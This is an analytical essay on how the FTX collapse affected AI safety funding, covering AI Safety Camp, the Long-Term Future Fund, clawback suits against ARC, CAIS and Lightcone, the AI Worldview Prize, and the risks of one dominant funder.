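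The camp has kept going on much less money per participant. For the tenth edition, it raised enough for the budget version, priced at $58,000, rather than the normal version, which would have cost $313,000 and included a third organiser and stipends. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked for $300,000 and had raised $45,115, just over the $40,000 needed for 25 projects. For the twelfth edition, SFF agreed to match donations until the end of March 2026, and AI Safety Camp reported at one stage that up to $90,000 of this offer remained. In another appeal, it said the matched money was for low-income participants, teams' expenses and a $10,000 pay rise. One of the two organisers who had worked unpaid has since returned to research.

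Former participants, other small donors and SFF replaced part of the money the camp had expected from FTX. Although the budget shrank, the volunteer-run ninth edition started with 130 participants, compared with 52 in the previous edition.

### The case against the camp

Habryka did not think that funders had made a mistake. He had assessed the camp for the LTFF and recommended against a grant. He liked what the early camps had achieved, but he found nearly all the new research projects unpromising and thought the people leading them were much weaker than in previous years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few.

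A reader of the January appeal argued that the camp probably no longer attracted the strongest applicants because MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with well-known mentors, had become more prestigious. The reader also found that only two of the papers the camp listed dated from 2022 or later. Arb Research, a consultancy the camp had hired, estimated in preliminary work that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000. The reader objected that the camp had paid for this evaluation, and that a head count is not very informative when a few researchers produce most of the valuable work.

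The organisers replied that the camp was meant for people whom MATS misses or who can't give up their jobs to attend it. Some participants later got into MATS. The organisers did not select projects for their chances of publication, preferring to let people try unusual ideas. Bushnaq added that the camp had listed only eight papers in total, so even its best years looked poor by that measure.

The organisers are probably right about the papers. Their success stories are a less convincing answer to Habryka, because he also thought well of the early camps. The success of alumni at Apollo doesn't show whether the camp was still worth funding after it changed how it chose projects, and most people from the later editions had not had time to achieve much by January 2024.

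### The LTFF under pressure

For most independent researchers and small programmes, the LTFF was the obvious place to apply, because it already made the same kind of grant as the Future Fund's regrantors. Between January 2022 and April 2023 it paid out $12.2 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000. Gergely Szucs, for example, received $70,000 in June 2022 for six months of alignment research, and later joined Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical programme. The LTFF also gave MATS $316,000.

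The Long-Term Future Fund reported that it received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. FTX's collapse can explain little more than the smaller rise in 2023, because applications roughly doubled in 2022 and the Future Fund was open for more than eight months of that year. Some of the 2023 rise may have come from the wave of interest in AI after ChatGPT.

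The shortage of money is easier to connect to FTX. The LTFF raised its funding threshold at the end of 2022 because there was less money for its kind of project. The new threshold would have ruled out 28% of the grants it made earlier that year, but this did not save enough. On 3 July 2023 the fund had $992,871 left and was spending about $1 million a month, so it paused roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that had passed the new threshold.

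If the applications of 2023 were about as good as the grants of early 2022, 72 out of every 100 would have passed the higher threshold. The hold would have delayed about 29 of these, leaving 43 that the LTFF could pay immediately. By this rough calculation, the hold mattered about as much as the threshold, which received more attention.

In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, someone who had applied to the LTFF at the end of April reported sending two emails over four months and getting no reply. The LTFF apologised for missing them. A delay like this can harm someone with no other income as much as a rejection, since after a clear rejection they at least know to look for a job.

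The Future Fund had also promised the LTFF itself $3.9 million, and at least part of this arrived. In an online discussion started by Habryka, a reader of the court papers reported that the LTFF's American parent charity had agreed to return its FTX money from 2022. About $750,000 of that was for the LTFF, roughly a fifth of the promised amount. The LTFF may have received more through its British parent charity, which returned about $4.2 million, but the papers did not cover how that sum was divided.

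Together, the two charities repaid everything they had received from FTX in 2022. *EV updates: FTX settlement and the future of EV* says they used only money from FTX and from donors who had agreed to this use. The LTFF therefore lost whatever it had received from FTX, but its other donors did not have to cover the repayment.

### Two dollars for one

The Future Fund's collapse also drew attention to how much the LTFF relied on Open Philanthropy. In 2022 Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding, by the LTFF's own count, and covered all the running costs of EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation. The LTFF's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy, so a researcher whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could apply to the LTFF and find an Open Philanthropy employee in charge.

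Both organisations wanted more distance after the collapse, partly so that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. In 2023 Bergal agreed to step down as chair. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a six-month matching offer, under which it would add two dollars for every dollar the LTFF raised from other donors, up to $3.5 million. The offer excluded very large donors, because the aim was to attract new supporters rather than make the LTFF dependent on another rich one.

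EA Funds expected donations to the LTFF to continue at about $120,000 a month, or $360,000 with the match, which was $640,000 less than the LTFF thought it could spend well. But by 21 December, about four months into the scheme, the LTFF had claimed the full $3.5 million in matching funds, so other donors must have given at least $1.75 million, or nearly $440,000 a month. EA Funds' other matched fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, had claimed only $1.3 million.

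The match worked well as fundraising for the LTFF, but it was an odd route to independence because Open Philanthropy supplied two thirds of the matched money, a larger share than in 2022. Open Philanthropy's contribution now depended on whether other people trusted the LTFF enough to donate, and its staff no longer had to judge the fund's value each year. But researchers paid by the LTFF that winter still relied largely on money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Open Philanthropy had promised nothing beyond the six months.

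### Was a higher threshold right?

A fund that can't pay for everything should drop its weakest grants first, and the LTFF had made some that are hard to justify when money is short. Its 2022 grants include $15,000 for a science-fiction or fantasy novel based on the effective altruism community, though the LTFF did not publish which grants fell below the new threshold.

Its managers also had doubts about larger grants. Linchuan Zhang had recommended $200,000 for the founders of Manifold Markets, the prediction-market company, mainly because the team seemed unusually capable. In June 2023 Zhang was still broadly glad of the grant but less sure of its value, and noted that $200,000 mattered more now that so much other funding had disappeared.

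There was also a case for having fewer researchers work alone. When the LTFF gave Joseph Bloom $50,000 to study the inner workings of AI systems, Thomas Larsen, who assessed the application, encouraged him to apply for jobs at safety organisations too, because researchers usually get more done there. A higher threshold for grants might have helped the field if it had only moved people into such jobs, but Larsen thought Bloom would probably not get one because competition was so strong.

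Ratings can also miss good work. Habryka disagreed with most of the research directions that Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, had chosen over several years, but he counted the LTFF's grants to Turner among its best because the work kept producing more insight than he had expected. The first grant, in 2020, was for $30,000. A stricter fund might have rejected someone like him at the start, before there was any work to change the assessor's mind.

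The higher threshold was reasonable for a fund with so little money, even if it meant the field lost some good researchers. The hold on grants is harder to justify as a judgement of quality, since the LTFF had already decided they were worth making.

### The end of the LTFF

By 2026 the LTFF was a much smaller part of the field, giving perhaps $3 million a year, down from a pace of about $9 million a year in 2022 and early 2023. EA Funds had become part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and *EA Funds and CEA are merging* had said that the LTFF would continue. *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* said that some applicants had waited too long and that the funds had done too little fundraising. At that point the plan was to hire full-time leaders for the LTFF and give it a new strategy.

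The LTFF's managers stepped back in August 2026 and closed the fund. Caleb Parikh, who had led it, gave the reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Many other funders had entered AI safety since the LTFF began in 2017, and the managers thought they could achieve more elsewhere, for instance through Habryka's Lightcone Commons. Parikh had also come to choose grants partly by how much trouble they would cause the Centre for Effective Altruism. Grants to individuals were among those that took the most legal work, so they had become difficult to make even when there was money for them.

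The LTFF had made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million. It set aside about $2.8 million of its remaining money for existing applicants and other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the fund will take applications all year round and usually make grants below $150,000. It argues that a first $25,000 often decides whether someone can try out an idea, and that many institutional funders don't make grants that small. Unlike the LTFF, the new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. But it started with only about $1 million, roughly what the LTFF was spending each month in the spring of 2023, and must raise the rest of its money. Giving What We Can expects to evaluate the fund in early 2027, once it has made enough grants, according to *Our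 plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

Individuals have other places to apply. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, began making quick grants to people and new projects in 2026 and planned to give about $4 million that year. That is more than the LTFF had recently been giving, but less than half of what the LTFF gave at its peak.

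## Three organisations and the return of FTX money

Organisations that had received their FTX money in full could still lose it, because FTX's new managers had to recover what they could for the people the exchange owed. AI Safety Camp froze $255,000 for this reason. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Lightcone Infrastructure could lose much more. How badly each was hurt depended mainly on how much it had already spent and which other donors it could turn to.

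| Organisation | Received from FTX | Unspent when FTX failed | Returned | Main donors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | $1.25 million | Most | All, less expenses | Probably Open Philanthropy |
| CAIS | At least $6.5 million | Probably most | Unclear | Open Philanthropy |
| Lightcone | About $4 million | Almost nothing | $1.7 million | Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, Jed McCaleb and readers |

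### How an estate can reclaim a gift

When a company goes bankrupt, its property becomes an estate, and the estate's managers use it to pay creditors. Section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code also lets them sue to undo some payments the company made in the two years before the bankruptcy. They can do this if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and received less than fair value in return.

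Gifts are especially exposed to such claims. An insolvent exchange that gives $1 million to a research charity gets nothing its creditors can sell, however good the research is, whereas they could sell computers bought with the same money. A charity that acted honestly and has already spent the gift may still have to repay it from other funds.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund had opened only that February, so every grant it paid fell within the two years. Older gifts were less likely to be reclaimed. The American branch of Effective Ventures agreed to repay its FTX money from 2022, which Habryka put at $22.5 million based on the court papers, and the estate appears to have dropped its claims to gifts from 2018 and 2019 when it did so. According to the papers, suing many of the people who had received smaller grants through the charity would also not be worth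 the cost.

The estate had until November 2024 to sue. In early 2023, experts were already speculating that it would pursue anyone who had received FTX's money, according to Fortune (2023). A cautious charity therefore had to keep its grant in the bank, rather than spend it on research, for up to two years without knowing whether the estate would sue. Grantees outside the United States could have to wait longer, and one in New Zealand expected to be certain only after six years.

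Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thinks the law treats charities unfairly. A 1998 act protects some donations, but only from individuals, and he would extend it to donations from companies and foundations. Another commenter replied that this would not have helped Lightcone, because the act doesn't protect donations made with intent to defraud creditors. Shortening the two-year period would also encourage the owners of failing companies to give their money away before creditors could reach it.

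The commenter added that a charity that spends a grant has at least advanced its own purposes, while the victims have received nothing. This is a good reason for charities to repay something, but a weaker reason to demand the full amount from a charity that no longer has it.

### The Alignment Research Center

ARC, a non-profit founded by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, decided to return its $1.25 million from FTX before anyone had sued it. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said that the money belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set the money aside until it was clear how to return it responsibly.

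ARC considered this an easy decision because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were willing to replace the money. It thought the decision was harder for organisations that had spent their grants, especially on projects they would not have started without FTX.

ARC did not name these supporters, but Open Philanthropy's grant to ARC in November 2022 was also for exactly $1.25 million, so it very probably replaced the FTX money. ARC announced no cuts. Its budget stayed about the same after the collapse, but more of it came from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder.

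In 2024 ARC returned the grant to the estate, after deducting legal and administrative expenses. BERI, a charity that helps university groups working on existential risk, returned all its FTX money. Stanford University said it would return the roughly $5.5 million it had received, mostly for work on pandemics (Fortune, September 2023). Returning a grant in full was easiest for organisations that still had the money or were rich enough not to need it.

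### The Center for AI Safety

CAIS was formed in April 2022, and FTX paid it $6.5 million between May and September, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. The Future Fund's published list shows only two grants for projects connected with CAIS, up to $490,000 for ML Safety Scholars and $50,000 for the contest on detecting trojans. The list therefore omits most of what may have been one of FTX's largest gifts to AI safety.

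The estate spoke to CAIS by phone in August 2023 and exchanged emails with it in early October, but complained that CAIS would not voluntarily account for the money. On 25 October the estate asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena, an order to hand over information. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that the estate wanted details of the payments and any contracts. The request was a step towards a possible claim and did not yet demand repayment. It is unclear how the matter ended, or whether CAIS returned any money.

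CAIS could probably have repaid most of FTX's money. Its 2022 tax filing, summarised in Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, shows $6.66 million in contributions, $0.82 million in spending and $5.94 million in year-end assets. The contributions barely exceed FTX's payments, so they cannot include the $5.16 million that Open Philanthropy awarded CAIS in November 2022, which Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists under 2023. Most of the year-end assets therefore probably came from FTX.

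Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) describes the November award only as general support and does not mention FTX, although the award looks like a rescue grant because it came in the month when CAIS's main donor failed.

Open Philanthropy gave CAIS another $4.0 million for general support in April 2023. The money came through Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose *Center for AI Safety* (2023) presents the grant as a continuation of the November support. CAIS had also received $1.43 million in February, mainly for a fellowship for philosophers. Good Ventures notes that the February grant also supported prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022, where the trojan contest took place, so it may have replaced the Future Fund's $50,000 too.

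In October 2023, the same month the estate requested a subpoena, Open Philanthropy (2023) recommended a final grant of $1.87 million. It called this an "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of operations, but gave no reason for ending its support. The timing alone is poor evidence that the FTX dispute was the cause.

The four grants came to about $12.5 million in under a year, nearly twice what FTX had paid. Even if CAIS had returned all the FTX money to the estate, it would have had more money than before, and there is no sign that it cut any programmes because of FTX. But it had come to depend heavily on one donor, which was now leaving. According to Grantable's records, Good Ventures gave $9.2 million, or about 71%, of the $13.0 million in grants to CAIS in 2023 and 2024. The next largest source, at $2.5 million, was the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, through which many separate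 donors give.

### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone had spent almost all of its roughly $4 million in FTX grants by the time of the collapse. It had spent most of the money on shared offices in Berkeley and on the websites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers publish and discuss their work. Lightcone was legally a project of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity known for workshops on reasoning, so the estate directed its demands at CFAR.

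On 13 May 2024 the estate sued CFAR, two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation in the Delaware bankruptcy court. PacerMonitor's docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists the case as a section 548 claim. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* puts the claim at $4.9 million, made up of a $2 million grant in March 2022 and 14 later transfers totalling $2.9 million.

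Protos separately lists $1 million for a deposit on the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel that Lightcone turned into a conference centre called Lighthaven. The $4.9 million appears to include this deposit already, because Habryka counted about $4 million in grants and $1 million for the hotel.

According to Habryka, Lightcone never owned the deposit. FTX had paid it to a company that held it until the sale was complete. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, and by the time the company tried to return the money, nobody at FTX was answering. The company still had the money when the estate sued.

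Before the suit, Lightcone, which had roughly $900,000 in assets and cash, had offered the estate about $700,000. The estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer. It also complained that CFAR had ignored its letters for months. Habryka replied that every lawyer he interviewed had advised him to wait, but that he now thought this advice was probably a mistake.

He had also asked donors for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and it had likewise offered no guarantee against repayment claims in its emergency call for Future Fund grantees. In 2023, SFF gave Lightcone barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts.

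The case was over by late November 2024. Lightcone paid $1.7 million to settle it, about 43% of the grants, and spent roughly $600,000, or about another 15%, on legal fees. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the settlement money, mostly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn expected to pay only half of what SFF's evaluators recommended for Lightcone until the withheld half added up to $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million in recommendations.

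Tallinn, another AI safety donor, therefore bore part of the loss from FTX's failure. His $1.7 million went to FTX's creditors to return FTX funding for work that Lightcone had already done, so that money could not pay for new research.

### Fewer donors, smaller plans

The settlement was only one of Lightcone's funding problems. Open Philanthropy could no longer support it because Good Ventures would not accept recommendations to fund organisations that built up the rationality community, the social network around LessWrong. Lightcone attributed the refusal to concern for Moskovitz's reputation and did not connect it with the FTX claim.

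Personal ties also limited Lightcone's funding options. About half of SFF's evaluators usually had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone, often because they were friends with its staff. Lightcone never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, because Habryka helped manage that fund. In such a small community, personal ties may leave an organisation with far fewer possible donors than the field has funders.

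The cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023. The blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000, and many readers of LessWrong contributed too. Lightcone was still asking for about $3 million in late 2024, and in a later appeal it said it needed about $2 million to get through another year.

Lightcone reports that its spending fell from $8 million a year to $3 million. FTX's collapse does not explain the whole reduction, much of which probably came from the end of building work on the hotel. Lightcone had bought the hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. Without that construction, its spending had averaged only about $2.3 million a year between 2020 and early 2023.

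FTX also affected the budget indirectly, by having encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. The hotel came with a loan that cost $1 million a year in interest. One payment had been postponed, so two fell due in the year after the 2024 appeal and took up $2 million of the planned $3 million. With little left over, Lightcone could not easily save money by dismissing staff.

The clearest loss was time, as Habryka spent most of his energy for a year on the legal defence. He put off plans for a research institute to succeed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed, because Lightcone was poorly placed to host a new project while the estate was suing it. He had set up a separate non-profit for future work, but by the time of the suit it had done little more than receive a $50 deposit.

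### Why Anthropic kept its money

FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic, far more than any of its grants to AI safety. Anthropic did not have to return the money because FTX had received shares in exchange, and these now belonged to FTX's estate. Anthropic could spend the money on staff and computers while the estate waited for a good moment to sell the shares.

The FTX estate gained by waiting to sell its Anthropic shares. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google agreed to up to $2 billion the following month. ABI, an American bankruptcy organisation, reported that the estate then asked for permission to sell its shares at what it judged to be the best time. The sale in March 2024 raised more than $880 million, according to Fortune (2025). That was at least $380 million more than FTX had invested, and about 300 times what ARC and Lightcone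 together returned.

Recipients of investments could still end up in court. The estate sued the investment firm K5 Global to recover $700 million, but later reached a settlement that FTX's chief executive, John Ray, called a "mutually beneficial solution" (Silicon UK's *FTX Reaches Settlement With Clinton-Linked K5*). The estate can benefit from keeping an investment that has grown, but a charity that has spent its grant on research has nothing comparable to offer, even if the research is excellent.

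### Full repayment at 2022 prices

The Anthropic sale and a recovery in cryptocurrency prices helped the estate repay far more than its advisers had first expected. In early 2024 the estate announced that it expected to repay customers in full. According to Longterm Wiki, this led former grantees to ask whether the estate still needed to sue to recover grants.

The estate still sued CFAR and Lightcone more than three months after the announcement. In November 2024 it filed over thirty suits within a few days, some of them against non-profits and political committees, as Molly White noted in her cryptocurrency newsletter. The estate paid creditors partly with recovered money, so a forecast of full repayment did not by itself make further claims unnecessary.

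Repayment "in full" meant repaying the dollar value of each customer's holdings, which the estate calculated using prices on 11 November 2022. A customer who had left one bitcoin at FTX was therefore owed about $17,000. By February 2025 bitcoin was trading at $96,000, so that sum would buy back only about 18% of one. Payments also took years, with a fourth round due to begin on 31 March 2026, according to Cryptocraft's *After Returning Billions Last Year, FTX Starts Another Creditor Payout Round* (2026).

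ARC had said in 2022 that it might change its mind about returning the grant if customers and creditors unexpectedly got all their money back. It returned the grant anyway, without saying whether this condition had been met. Customers could reasonably consider themselves fully repaid in dollars, unless they had wanted to keep their bitcoin.

The amounts were tiny for individual customers. If the estate had divided ARC's $1.25 million in proportion across the $8 billion that FTX was short in November 2022, a customer owed $10,000 would have received about $1.56. But every recipient of a modest grant could argue that returning it would make little difference to each customer, and together their grants were worth many millions.

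Full repayment of FTX's customers weakened the moral case for returning grants, most of all for charities that had already spent them. Lightcone could repay only by drawing on other donors or cutting its current work, and the customers already expected to recover their 2022 dollar balances. ARC still had most of its grant and a donor ready to replace it, so it could compensate customers for some of what they had missed with little harm to its research. Customers were still seeking compensation in May 2026, when the law firm Fenwick & West agreed to pay them $54 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026).

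## The AI Worldview Prize and the loss of a second judgement

Seven weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that AI might be a sideshow, that it might deserve even more of their attention, or that they might be working on the wrong parts of the problem. They strongly suspected that at least one of these was true, and finding out which could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

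The collapse ended the contest before its deadline. It also removed a funder that could have reached different conclusions from Open Philanthropy's, though how different they would have been is debatable.

### What the Future Fund offered

The questions were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the fund described as AI that could do any job a person can do, at a cost of $25 an hour or less. The fund also counted other AI that would transform the world as profoundly.

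| Proposition | Current probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI is developed by 2070, humanity will go extinct or lose much of its potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will be developed by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will be developed by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | Not offered |

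The probabilities were Nick Beckstead's own and did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team. He meant them as fair betting odds. At 20%, he would have been about equally willing to buy or sell a 20-cent ticket that paid $1 if AGI arrived by 2043.

Beckstead thought AGI was about twice as likely to arrive in a given year at the start of the period as in one at the end of the century. If the yearly chance falls steadily from 1.04 percentage points in late 2022 to 0.52 in 2100, the total reaches just under 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, which fits his figures well. The total by 2070 is about 41%. With a 15% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, the overall risk is therefore about 6%. An entrant who changed the 15% to 7% or 35% would have changed the overall risk to roughly 3% or 15%.

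The fund also offered smaller prizes for work that did not change its estimates as much. It offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions and the same for a standard critique of its position. It also promised $50,000 to each of the three most informative entries and $15,000 to each of the next three to ten.

The staff would judge the entries, but they recognised that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI might be reluctant to admit a mistake. They therefore planned to have the company Good Judgment choose superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, to check their decisions. If the superforecasters thought the staff had wrongly denied an entrant one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000, with a limit of one such entrant per question.

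Readers still criticised the contest. The staff did not promise to read every entry and would rely partly on people they trusted to point out the good ones. One reader replied that about half the winners of a recent Open Philanthropy contest had attracted almost no attention online, so good work by unknown authors could easily be missed. Another thought three months was enough to write up an existing argument but not to develop a new one. Oliver Habryka had begun an entry arguing that the risk was high, but could not tell which of Beckstead's beliefs he needed to change.

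The prize also covered only part of what a funder needs to know. Someone could accept all three probabilities and still think the fund should spend its money elsewhere, because nobody knew how to reduce the risk or because another danger was more urgent. A reader pointed out that such arguments seemed to fall outside the rules.

### Open Philanthropy's smaller contest

Open Philanthropy announced a replacement on 21 November 2022, ten days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, explained that Open Philanthropy did not want entrants' work to go to waste, and later confirmed that anything published since 23 September would be eligible. One entrant commented that he would probably never have written his essay without a financial incentive. He already had a part-time grant for AI safety, and he spent a week on the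 essay that would otherwise have gone to other business.

The new contest had $225,000 in prizes, with two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. The top prize was a thirtieth of the Future Fund's. But the Future Fund had guaranteed only six prizes, worth at least $195,000 in total if nobody won a larger one. Open Philanthropy therefore replaced the guaranteed money in full, but not the very large reward for changing a funder's position.

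Open Philanthropy (2023) asked about AGI by 2043 and the risk of catastrophe, but dropped the fixed thresholds and the question about 2100. Judges gave two thirds of the weight to how much an essay changed their beliefs and one third to how well it clarified the issues. The judges were anonymous Open Philanthropy employees, some of whom worked on global health. A reader of the first announcement had asked for judges from outside effective altruism, but the rules included no equivalent of the superforecasters.

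The judges disagreed widely with each other. They put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and about 45%, the same two figures at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Beckstead's figures fell within both ranges, so on these questions he differed less from Open Philanthropy than its employees differed from each other.

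Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and six winners.

| Prize | Winner | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI in the next 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to leap ahead of its alignment |
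| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI has less than a 1% chance of learning, by default, to fake agreement with its developers' goals |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparisons with other kinds of event can provide a starting estimate of the risk |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably not an existential threat |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Accounting for uncertainty at each step towards catastrophe lowers the estimate of risk |

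Most of the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, but Schukraft told a reader that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He was not surprised that sceptical entries won, since the contest was meant to find challenges to Open Philanthropy's position. The announcement did not give the judges' probabilities before and after the contest.

Some readers thought the judges had chosen badly. The essay on financial markets argued that interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, because people who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save. Zvi Mowshowitz and others objected that investors had not considered the possibility of transformative AI. Another commenter doubted that expecting it would raise rates, because excitement about AI could make people keener to invest and push rates down. The judges did not endorse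 every winning argument, though, and sometimes rewarded an essay for making a view they rejected easier to discuss.

Open Philanthropy considered the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risks the best recent challenge to its views on AI, and gave the institute a separate $75,000 for it. It had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research in December 2022. A dominant funder can evidently pay for criticism of its own beliefs, but the critics then depend on its money too.

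### How independent were the two funders?

According to the biography *Nick Beckstead*, Beckstead had moved from Open Philanthropy to the FTX Foundation only in November 2021, and Open Philanthropy staff also helped the new fund. The FTX Future Fund said the best grants its staff chose would mostly have found other funding, which did not surprise it given Beckstead's experience at Open Philanthropy.

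The two funders also relied on the same research. Beckstead based his probabilities largely on reports by three Open Philanthropy researchers, Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, and said he cited them so heavily because they were good and he knew them well. Open Philanthropy said its published work, including theirs, broadly represented the views of its contest judges. Agreement between the two funders about AI was therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would have been.

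Their methods of finding projects differed more. The Future Fund's staff had worried that the open call would bring in the same proposals other effective altruist funders were already receiving, but it also brought in new ones. They valued regranting partly because it covered their "blind spots". They also gave Longview Philanthropy $15 million to make its own grants, though mainly in subjects other than AI.

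A simple model shows why both similarities and differences matter. Suppose each funder accepts a project with probability *p*, and let *r* be the correlation between their decisions. If *r* is 0, one funder's answer tells an applicant nothing about the other's. If it is 1, they always give the same answer. Both accept with probability *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). Adding the two funders' separate chances counts these joint acceptances twice, so the chance that at least one accepts is 2*p* minus that amount, or

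1 − (1 − *p*)² − *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

The table uses an invented acceptance rate of 30% and invented correlations.

| Funders | At least one accepts | The second accepts after the first refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Two, with *r* = 0 | 51% | 30% |
| Two, with *r* = 0.8 | 34% | 6% |
| One | 30% | No second funder |

The last column, *p*(1 − *r*), matters most to an applicant the first funder has just turned down. When funders are highly correlated, that applicant has little reason to try another.

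Two funders with identical tastes can still make fairly independent decisions if they hear about different projects. Suppose both would like the same 60% of projects, but each hears of only half of all projects, independently of the other. Each then funds 30% of all projects, and together they fund 45%. The correlation between their decisions is only about 0.29. In this invented example, adding the second funder brings most of the benefit that a fully independent one would, even though the two never disagree about a project they both know.

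This describes the Future Fund better than a single high correlation does. The fund's staff probably made choices that overlapped heavily with Open Philanthropy's, while its regrantors and open call reached people whom Open Philanthropy might not have found. However, the model leaves out budget size. A second funder with identical judgement can still pay for good projects that the first cannot afford.

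### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

Open Philanthropy's recommendations also had to satisfy its main donors. In June 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding several small fields. It said these made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of its grants in any one area. Open Philanthropy's staff did not make the decision, which Good Ventures attributed to its leaders' limited time and energy. Good Ventures stressed that it was not judging the grantees' work.

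Neither organisation published a full list at the time. One reader named work on wild animals, invertebrates and digital minds, the last of which asks whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in exploring digital minds as a new field. Alexander Berger apologised to the affected grantees in Open Philanthropy's *An update from Good Ventures* and called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes.

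Moskovitz explained more fully in the comments that he felt responsible for what grantees did but could not know them all. He had disagreed with the results too often to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement by default, and he preferred to give up some potentially valuable work. A donor who reviews his own advisers' recommendations can block projects they accepted, but unlike a second funder, he does not give the projects they rejected another chance.

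### The case that one funder narrows research

Critics of concentrated funding worry about more than rejected applications. Their argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers adapt their work and public statements to the preferences of the main funder.
2. Those preferences partly reflect the beliefs and limits of a few people, and not only the quality of the research.
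3. Other funders do not fully make up for what the main funder rejects.
4. People treat agreement among researchers as evidence that their shared view is correct.
5. Therefore, one dominant funder narrows research and makes agreement look more independent than it is.

Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone had lost Open Philanthropy's support, told Moskovitz that the withdrawal was making people afraid to speak or act freely. Moskovitz accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", though he was relying on Habryka's account and said he had not intended it. Another commenter said they had never seen anyone except Habryka express frustration with Moskovitz. Someone else replied that they had heard a great deal of frustration with Open Philanthropy over the years, along with praise. Grantees complaining mainly in private would explain the difference, but these comments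 are weak evidence from people with strong feelings about the dispute.

A funder can narrow a field as effectively by selecting researchers who share its views as by pressing researchers to change theirs. One objection to the claim that researchers adapt is that most of them chose AI safety because they already believed in it, so Open Philanthropy may only be selecting people who agree with it. But if a funder supports ten people who independently reached the same conclusion and rejects ten who did not, the funded researchers will all agree without any of them having been dishonest.

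Good Ventures' withdrawal is the best evidence that a funder's preferences reflect more than the quality of research, because the foundation denied that quality was the reason. Moskovitz said that stress, attention and political influence limited him more than money did. A critic could reply that every donor has such limits, that Good Ventures gave up less than 5% of its grants, and that it later changed course. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would again consider digital minds, along with more right-of-centre work on AI policy and some research on humanity's long-term future.

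Even a field that takes up only 1% of a very large foundation's budget can still depend on that foundation for nearly all its money. Sixteen months is also a long time for a research group to wait, and the same donors made both the decision to leave and the decision to return.

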